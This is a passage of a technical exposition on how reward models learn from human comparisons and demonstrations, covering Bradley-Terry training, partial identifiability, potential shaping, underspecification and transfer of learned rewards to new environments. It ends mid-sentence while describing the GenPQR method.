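# Underspecification of neural reward models and generalization under distribution shift

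## Reward models, identifiability and underspecification

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to estimate how good a piece of behaviour is. Its input is usually a prompt and a language model's response, and its output is a single number, where higher means better. The network stands in for a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every state, action or response. A game's score is already such a rule, but nobody knows how to write one down for answering a medical question well.

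In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed splitting agent design into two problems. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. They expected this to deal with a class of badly specified objectives, provided the user supplies the right data and the reward model generalises correctly.

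Language model developers adopted the scheme, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on those comparisons and then optimised the language model against it. Newer recipes have more stages, and for mathematics and code the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer. Reward models still cover much of what a program cannot check. The last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for instance, used both kinds of reward.

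### Learning a reward from comparisons

Annotators find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to give each one a calibrated mark. A typical dataset is therefore a list of triples: a prompt $x$, the response $y^+$ that the annotator chose, and the response $y^-$ that lost. To get from choices to numbers, developers use an assumption that Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, the probability becomes

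$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over the dataset, of

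$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the network scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13, compared with about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and annotators don't supply a target score for either response.

The network is usually a language model with a new last layer. A language model converts a text into a long vector, its hidden representation, and a final matrix converts that vector into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. A reward model replaces the matrix with a single vector $w$, the scalar head. In the notation of *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models that learn inverted values, the reward is $r(x,y) = w^{\top}h(x,y)$, where $h$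 is the final layer's activation at the last token. The layers below the head start out as a language model already trained on other text. According to Lambert, developers commonly go through the comparison data only once, to avoid overfitting, and most reward models have no regularisation, meaning no added term that favours some solutions over others. Other designs include networks that predict whether an answer is correct and language models prompted to act as judges, but the Bradley-Terry version is the most common.

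Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze what training would recover if the comparisons were unlimited and the network were flexible enough to fit them perfectly. They prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs of responses, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probability and the network's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If human preferences have the Bradley-Terry form, the best fit gives the right probability for almost every pair in the data. If they do not, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, training finds the nearest Bradley-Terry approximation.

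The probabilities do not uniquely determine the rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any amount $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the rewards leaves every probability unchanged, because the amount cancels in the difference between rewards.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the KL divergence between the selected responses and the language model's ordinary output. For $n = 16$ the bound is about 1.8, so the shift is small, but each answer requires sixteen generations.

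Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$. The policy should earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same language model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

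The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one response scores $\beta$ points higher than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of about 2.7. A prompt-dependent amount $C(x)$ multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, and $Z(x)$ removes it. Best-of-n selection compares responses to one prompt only, so there too $C(x)$ makes no difference.

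Errors that vary from one response to another do not cancel, because both methods favour the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake. Both methods also move the language model's output away from the responses that annotators saw. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, it does not correct the reward model. Part of the shift also exists before optimisation begins, because the annotated responses generally come from a policy other than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

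### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Much of the theory about what data can reveal about a reward was developed for a different kind of data, demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the problem from Ng and Russell (2000), who wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to find reward functions for building agents that succeed in a given domain. But a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell added a maximum-margin rule: the expert's total reward should exceed that of every alternative policy by as much as possible.

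The proofs mostly concern a finite Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a rule $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. Since the states and actions are finite, the reward function is a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, so ten states and four actions make 400 entries. Lambert describes a chatbot that answers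 one prompt as a very short case, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the one action, and no further state follows.

### Three reasons why a reward can stay open

In a prompt-answering task where people value only correctness, several wrong reward functions could do as well on the training comparisons as the right one, for quite different reasons.

A reward function could equal correctness plus five points for every response to a chemistry prompt. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so no number of comparisons can reveal the extra five points. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when this kind of ambiguity remains even with infinite data. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, data from that source cannot distinguish $R_1$ from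 $R_2$. Demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour, however rich the data, determines a reward only up to a term built from a potential, which is a number attached to each state.

Partial identifiability is harmless if all the candidate rewards that $f$ cannot distinguish give the same $g$, where $g$ is whatever one wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The five chemistry points do not affect best-of-n selection, but they would cause errors if someone used the scores to compare answers to different prompts, or took the median score of several reward models, each with its own arbitrary $C(x)$.

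Another wrong reward function agrees with correctness on responses of up to 2,000 words and reverses it on longer ones, which no annotator saw. Here the cause is a gap in coverage. The longer responses lie outside the support of the training distribution (the set of inputs it can produce), so mismatches on them have zero weight in the loss. Coverage can also have gaps between responses that do appear in the data. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, and nothing links the two pairs, the data don't determine the order of A and C. Comparing B with C would connect them. Pukdee and colleagues call this property connectivity, and find that the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on two factors, connectivity and the size of the differences in reward.

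Strictly, a coverage gap is also a form of partial identifiability if the data distribution is held fixed, since more samples from that distribution would never fill it. Some theorems describe both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations determine a reward up to potential terms and up to arbitrary changes on states and actions that optimal behaviour reaches with probability zero. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a few hundred comparisons of long responses would expose the 2,000-word reversal, whereas the chemistry points would remain after any number of comparisons within a prompt.

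The last candidate rewards a confident tone. Suppose the more confident response is also the correct one in 98 of every 100 pairs, and annotators choose the correct response 75% of the time. A reward model that always prefers the correct response would then predict 75% of their choices, and one that always prefers the more confident response would predict 74%. This difference is within the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs. Unlimited data would separate the two models, but a real training run uses finite data and may produce either.

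D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors from the same data and model specification that do equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh examples from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The predictor it returns can depend on details that nobody chose for their effect on behaviour, such as the random seed that sets the network's initial weights. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seeds in experiments and found that reward models are underspecified in this sense.

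D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a shortcut. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink carried information about the diagnosis, so the best possible predictor on that data would use it, and every well-trained copy should have the same defect. Copies from an underspecified pipeline have different defects, so researchers can detect the problem by training several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the results on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

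Partial identifiability is therefore a property of the data, while underspecification is a property of the whole procedure that turns data into a model. Either can occur without the other. A maximum-margin rule may return the same reward function every time from demonstrations that fit many others equally well, and that reward function may still be wrong. In the tone example, the pipeline is underspecified because its own test cannot tell the candidates apart, even though enough comparisons would eventually identify the right one. Accuracy is a particularly coarse test because it records only which response scored higher, not by how much.

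### From tables to networks

For rewards in a finite table, theorists have worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of data, and many of those changes do not affect the optimal policy. These results assume that the data are unlimited, that the learner fits them exactly, and that it can set each entry of the table without changing the others.

Unlike a table with a separate entry for each response, a neural network computes all its scores from the same parameters, so an update that raises the score of one response also changes the scores of others. Reward models need this sharing to be useful, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a table would have no scores for the rest. But the sharing also means that a network gives a definite score to every response, however unfamiliar, and the score doesn't indicate whether any comparison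 in the dataset is relevant to that response.

Leike and colleagues' condition that the reward model "generalizes correctly" depends on which guarantees for tabular reward models carry over to neural networks, and on what that implies for inputs unlike the training data. Outside the support of the training comparisons, the data alone cannot determine the score. It also depends on the functions the network can express, its initial representation and how the optimiser moves through the possible fits. The theorems about tabular models include none of these factors.

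## What can be proved about rewards stored in a finite table

For rewards stored in a finite table, Skalse and colleagues list exactly which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each data source $f$, even with unlimited data. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and these groups make up the invariance partition of $f$. Each use of the reward, such as finding an optimal policy, also has a partition, which groups rewards that lead to the same result. The ambiguity in the data does not affect that use if rewards in the same group of $f$'s partition are always in the same group of the use's partition.

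If an object computed from a reward does not determine that reward, nothing computed from that object alone can determine it either. A Q-function, for example, gives the expected discounted reward $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy from then on. Any change to the reward that leaves the Q-function unchanged also leaves every policy computed from that Q-function unchanged, so observing the policy cannot reveal the change. Two data sources can leave different changes to the reward undetected, and combining them then leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. Within a single environment, however, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar changes undetected.

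### Shaping, redistribution and masking

Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, suppose an agent in a world with two states, A and B, chooses its next state at each step. It earns 1 for every step that ends in B, and the discount rate is 0.9. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it, both with a potential of 0 in A.

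| Step | Original reward | Shaped, potential of B = 10 | Shaped, potential of B = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 37 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −40 |

An agent that starts in A, goes to B and stays there collects a discounted total of 10 in all three columns, although they seem to describe different goals: the original rewards being in B, the next rewards only arriving there, and the last penalizes staying. In the last column, the agent gets 37 and then loses 3 at every later step, a loss of 27 after discounting. An agent in B that visits A and comes straight back ends up exactly one point worse off than if it had stayed, again in all three columns.

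The totals agree because the potentials cancel. Each arrival in a state adds its discounted potential, and the next departure subtracts the same amount. Over a complete trajectory only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, which no action can change. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the episode ends after the response, and the potential of a final state is zero by definition, so shaping subtracts $\Phi(x)$ from the reward of every response to prompt $x$. The five extra points for chemistry prompts are therefore potential shaping, with a potential of −5 on those prompts.

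S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible successor states while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose an action leads to state C or state D with equal probability. A reward of +1 for C and −1 for D averages 0, and so does a reward of −1 for C and +1 for D. An agent that maximises expected reward treats the two schemes alike.

A mask, the tabular version of a gap in coverage, lets the rewards of some set of transitions take any value. The relevant sets are the impossible transitions, which have probability zero in the environment, and the unreachable transitions, which appear in no trajectory from a permitted starting state.

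### What behaviour and comparisons determine

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. Lowering the reward for an inferior action by any amount does not change that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that seeing all the optimal actions in every state determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. These can give each state a new value and penalise inferior actions by any amount, as long as the same actions remain optimal.

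Less perfect behaviour is more informative. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks better actions more often but also makes mistakes, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(A^*(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

$Q^*$ is the Q-function of an optimal policy, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under that policy. The advantage, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. The agent makes bad mistakes less often than slight ones, so we can infer how much worse each action is from how often the agent takes it. This determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

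Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the missing information for a closely related agent, one that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. They let the reward depend on the state and action but not on the successor. With ten states and four actions the table has 40 entries. The four action probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, and ten remain free, one for each state. For any choice of values $v(s)$, the reward

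$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

explains the observed policy $\pi$ perfectly, with $v$ as the agent's value function.

Comparisons can close this gap. Skalse and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to trajectories by replacing the reward of a response with the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. If annotators compare all possible fragments of trajectories, the dataset includes comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose sum is zero. The probability of preferring the step then determines its reward, and only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. In the two-state world, an annotator following the original reward is indifferent between a step from A to B and a step from B to B. An annotator following the reward in the second column would choose the step from A to B more than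 99.99% of the time, although an agent optimising either reward behaves identically.

Comparisons of complete trajectories alone again leave some shaping undetected. Shaping changes each trajectory's total reward by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels in the comparison if every starting state has the same potential.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data never reveal |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
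| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of all trajectory fragments | New values for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and new values for unreachable transitions |

Every row of the table is good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. That is a strong positive result, but it assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the annotators' noise. Much of the information in comparisons comes from the noise, because how often people choose the worse option shows how close the two options are. Annotators who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect comparisons of fragments carry less information than noisy ones and, in some environments, too little to determine an optimal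 policy. Real annotators are unlikely to make mistakes in exactly the proportions the model assumes.

### Segments of equal length

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, are less optimistic about comparisons. They study the same basic model, which they call partial return, in which people prefer the segment of behaviour with the larger sum of rewards. But they consider datasets in which the two segments always have the same length, as is usual in practice, and they do not assume that the discount rate is known. They find three situations in which a reward function that fits unlimited data perfectly need not have the same optimal policies as the true one.

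Without noise, preference comparisons may not determine which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky action earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Annotators who always choose the larger reward rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices can't distinguish the two. Noise helps in principle, because the error rate depends on the size of the prize. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would wrongly prefer safety to winning about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9. Unlimited data would reveal this difference, but no real dataset repeats one comparison often enough to detect it.

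Tasks that can end early cause a different failure. Adding a constant to every step's reward raises the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the preference probabilities do not change, but the optimal policy may. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the agent receives 1 for each step it spends away from the goal, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments, where the partial-return model performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they added a workaround. The fragments in Skalse and colleagues' theorem have different lengths, so adding a constant does change the preference probabilities there.

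In the remaining case, each segment is a single step. The sum is then one reward, which the discount rate does not affect. Single-step comparisons therefore cannot determine which discount rate is right, even though two agents with the same reward but different rates can have different optimal policies.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, the sum of $-A^*(s,a)$ over its steps, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always lead to a reward with the correct optimal policies, with or without noise. This holds because optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the comparisons identify the optimal segments and therefore the optimal actions. The regret model also predicted human subjects' choices in a delivery game better than partial return did.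 However, it assumes that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible for tasks in which they have little expertise.

### Using the reward in a new environment

People often want a reward function, rather than a copy of the expert's behaviour, because they hope to use it under different conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Let $\tau_1$ be the transition probabilities where the data come from and $\tau_2$ those where the agent will act. For any true reward $R_1$ and any target function $L(s,a)$, S′-redistribution under $\tau_1$ can turn $R_1$ into a reward $R_2$ whose average under $\tau_2$ equals $L(s,a)$ for every state and action where the two environments differ. A learner that cannot detect S′-redistribution might therefore return a reward that fits the data perfectly but favours arbitrary behaviour in the new environment.

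For example, if the action that leads to C or D has even odds, the reward pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both average 0. If the odds change to 90 to 10 in favor of C, the first pair averages +0.8 and the second −0.8. An agent with the first pair then chooses the action over a safe alternative worth 0, while an agent with the second chooses the alternative. Larger rewards can produce any new average. The pair (+125, −125), for instance, still averages 0 at even odds but averages 100 at the new ones. The general proof has the same structure. At each state and action, fixing the old and new averages imposes two linear conditions on the rewards for the successors, and some choice of rewards satisfies both if the two sets of probabilities differ.

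The theorem holds for even a tiny change in the odds, but a tiny change requires extreme rewards. If the odds move from 50–50 to 51–49, the rewards must be +50 and −50 to produce an average of 1. If no reward may exceed 1 in size, the average can move by at most 0.02. The theorem does not limit the size of rewards, so it describes the worst candidate that fits the data, which a particular learner may or may not select.

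The result covers every data source that depends on the reward only through a Q-function, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. It does not cover comparisons based on summed rewards, because an annotator who sees the outcome and prefers C to D distinguishes (+1, −1) from (−1, +1). It does cover regret-based comparisons, because they depend on the reward only through the advantage $A^*$, which can be computed from the optimal Q-function. Annotators who judge the quality of decisions therefore provide better data for finding the best policy in the same environment but worse data for transferring the reward to another.

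#### Rewards that ignore the successor state

The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the successor state. If the table has one entry for each state and action, reward cannot be redistributed among successors. Shaping then becomes the problem, because its potential term must be averaged over successors using the old transition probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that rewards which fit the same behaviour equally well can therefore predict different behaviour once the probabilities change.

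Econometricians often fix the free number in each state by choosing an anchor action there and assuming its reward is known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the standard proof that this determines all the other rewards, and calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it "far from innocuous". The two-state world supports both views to some extent. If the analyst assumes that staying put earns nothing, the fit yields the second column of the table, with 10 for choosing B while in A, 0 for staying in either state and −10 for choosing A while in B. In the original environment, that reward leads to the right policy.

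Now suppose that choosing B while in A succeeds only one time in ten, and that the table still assigns rewards to choices rather than outcomes. The true reward is 1 for choosing B in either state, so an agent already in B should stay. Under the fitted reward, staying in B is worth 0, while going back to A and repeatedly trying to leave it, at 10 points per attempt, is worth about 65, so the agent leaves B. The fitted reward matched the original data perfectly, so those data could not have revealed the problem.

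Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues published in 2018, tries to separate the fitted score into reward and potential. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term plus a shaping term. In one test described in the survey, experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy copied by an earlier imitation method failed entirely, while an agent retrained on the separated reward developed a new crawling gait. According to Kang, the separation is guaranteed only under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any condition fails, the ambiguity from shaping returns.

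### Small errors in the discount rate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the related question of whether a learner whose model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong will infer a reward that is only slightly wrong, or could infer one that is badly wrong. Answering this requires a measure of distance between rewards. Comparing tables entry by entry would be misleading, since the first two columns for the two-state world differ by up to 10 and still lead to the same policy.

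Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). The calculation first replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One possible representative is the advantage function of a fixed policy, which neither transformation changes. The calculation then divides the representative by its size, so that doubling every reward makes no difference. The distance is the size of the difference between the two standardised rewards, which can be halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and a reward and its exact opposite are at distance 1.

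Standardising requires a particular set of transition probabilities and a particular discount rate, and the distance can change abruptly with either. Suppose a learner finds a reward from data generated at discount rate $\gamma_1$, and an agent then uses it at rate $\gamma_2$. The potentials no longer cancel completely:

$$R + \gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \;=\; \big[R + \gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

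The bracket is ordinary, harmless shaping at the new rate, but the last term changes the reward. For the column with a potential of 40, raising the discount rate from 0.9 to 0.95 adds $-0.05 \times 40 = -2$ to every step that ends in B. This turns the original reward of +1 for such steps into −1, so the best policy is now to stay out of B. The STARC distance between this column and the original reward is 0 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 1, the largest possible, at 0.95.

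Even if the rate changes only from 0.9 to 0.901, a potential of 2,000 reverses the reward in the same way. The same arithmetic applies when the learner assumes a different discount rate from the one the demonstrator uses. Such errors are likely with human data. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones, rather than by a constant factor per step.

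As with changed transition probabilities, this result is about the worst reward in the group. A learner biased toward small numbers would avoid a potential of 2,000, but because of that bias and not because of the data.

### Observing several environments or experts

Rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment may be distinguishable in another, so a natural remedy is to collect data from more than one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish representational ambiguity, which no environment would resolve and which they regard as superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from observing the agent in too few environments. To find a reward on $d$ states to within an error $\epsilon$, a learner that can place the agent in any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments. When the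 choice of environments is limited, as is more realistic, they give a procedure that repeatedly picks the one expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of the same randomness-seeking agent under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a simple way to see what "sufficiently different" means. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same new reward in both, because that new reward would explain all the data equally well.

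Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. Each expert's behaviour gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown value function, $v^1$ or $v^2$. Both formulas describe the same reward, so one can set them equal. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, this produces $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ linear equations in $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

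$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|\mathcal{A}|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. It is always less than $2|\mathcal{S}|$, because adding a constant to every reward does not affect any of the experts. The constant is harmless in tasks that run forever, but Knox and colleagues' grid world shows that it can matter when an agent is able to end the episode.

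If the experts share an environment and differ only in their discount rates, the condition is simpler. Each action's transition matrix is subtracted from the first action's, and the stacked differences must have rank $|\mathcal{S}|-1$. The two-state world meets this condition because choosing A and choosing B lead to different states, so the difference between their matrices has rank 1. Behaviour at rates of 0.9 and 0.95 would therefore rule out both of the shaped columns. At 0.95, for example, the column with a potential of 10 is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for each step ending in B, so a noisy agent with that reward would choose B less consistently than the real expert does.

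Some ambiguity remains no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose future depends only on its own past, such as the weather, customer demand or stock market movements. A driver may hate rain but cannot change the weather, so the driver's choices do not depend on how much the rain itself matters. A chatbot's prompt is also exogenous in single-turn tasks, since no response affects which prompt arrives. Adding more annotators, however different their circumstances, would therefore not reveal the value of receiving a chemistry question.

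The rank condition is also fragile in practice because analysts usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Two nearly identical environments may satisfy the condition only because of such errors, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for estimated matrices. They also show that, under a further condition on the environments, any reward consistent with two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

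Restricting the table also reduces the number of candidates. If the reward must be a weighted sum of $d$ chosen features, the unknowns are the $d$ weights, and Rolland and colleagues show that fewer features make identification easier. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that vary over time. Among all the reward sequences that explain a policy, they look for the one that changes least often, and they give an algorithm that finds it exactly in polynomial time. They also look for the sequence that needs the fewest features. These restrictions supply information that the data lack, so the answer is only as reliable as the restriction. If people's actual reward depends on something outside the chosen features, the learner cannot recover it even with unlimited data.

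## What changes when a neural network replaces the table

A neural network also restricts the rewards a learner can return to those that some setting of its parameters can produce. This restriction is hard to write down, whereas a short list of chosen features is not. Its effect depends on whether the training data cover the input. Where they do, almost all of the tabular theory still holds, given unlimited data and a perfect fit. Elsewhere, the tabular theorems do not constrain the reward, but a network still returns a definite score.

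### Inputs that the data cover

As Pukdee and colleagues proved, a perfect fit to unlimited comparisons gives the right preference probability for almost every pair in the data. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so equal probabilities imply equal reward differences. If $r^*$ is the true reward, then

$$r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2) = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2).$$

This argument also holds for a neural network if some setting of its parameters produces the true reward differences and training finds such a setting. Differences add up along a chain of compared pairs, so the network must also have the right difference between any two responses that a chain connects.

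The words "almost every" need more care when inputs are continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot. In a finite table, an exception with probability zero is an entry that never occurs. With continuous inputs, every point has probability zero, so a theorem has to deal with sets of points. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves such a theorem for demonstrations in very general state and action spaces. Its expert acts for a fixed number of steps and maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes on a set that the expert reaches with probability zero. That set is the same for every reward, because such an expert gives every action a positive probability density. The ambiguities in continuous spaces are therefore the same as in the tabular case.

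A network can even remove a little ambiguity. Standard networks compute continuous functions, so if the true reward is also continuous, the learned and true rewards cannot differ only at an isolated point inside the support. They would also differ in a small region around that point, and the difference would be detectable in the data.

### The free constant for each prompt

The equation above does not determine the constant $C(x)$ for any prompt. The constant cancels when a system chooses among responses to one prompt, but it can distort the median of several reward models. In an example with three models, Models 1 and 2 score response A one point above B, and Model 3 scores B three points above A.

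| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Model 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Median | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Most of the models score A above B, but B has the higher median only because Model 3's constant lies between the other two. If each model's two scores added up to zero, the medians would be 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The constants don't affect which average is higher, because they shift both averages by the same amount.

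Eisenstein and colleagues remove the free constant by adding a small multiple of $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. If a prompt has only one pair, the network can make the sum exactly zero by shifting both scores equally, without changing the gap between them. With several overlapping pairs, the sums usually can't all be zero, so the term also distorts the gaps slightly, which is a reason to keep its weight small. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no free constant.

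A table would store each constant separately, but a network computes them all from the same parameters. The extra term therefore controls the constants on new prompts only as far as the network generalises.

### Demonstrations under function approximation

A network that learns from an expert's choices leaves one number free for each state, as the table does. Kang shows that action scores maximize the likelihood exactly when they reproduce the expert's choice probabilities in the states the data cover. In a task with many steps, the free numbers affect how the learner divides an action's value between immediate and later reward, so recovering a unique reward requires a further assumption.

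*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a general form for such assumptions, or normalisations, and a method that works with neural networks and continuous actions. The analyst chooses a reference distribution $\mu$ over actions and a number $g(s)$ for each state, and requires the average reward under $\mu$ to equal $g(s)$. An anchor action is the special case in which $\mu$ always picks the same action. The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to estimate the expert's policy $\pi$. It then uses regression to solve

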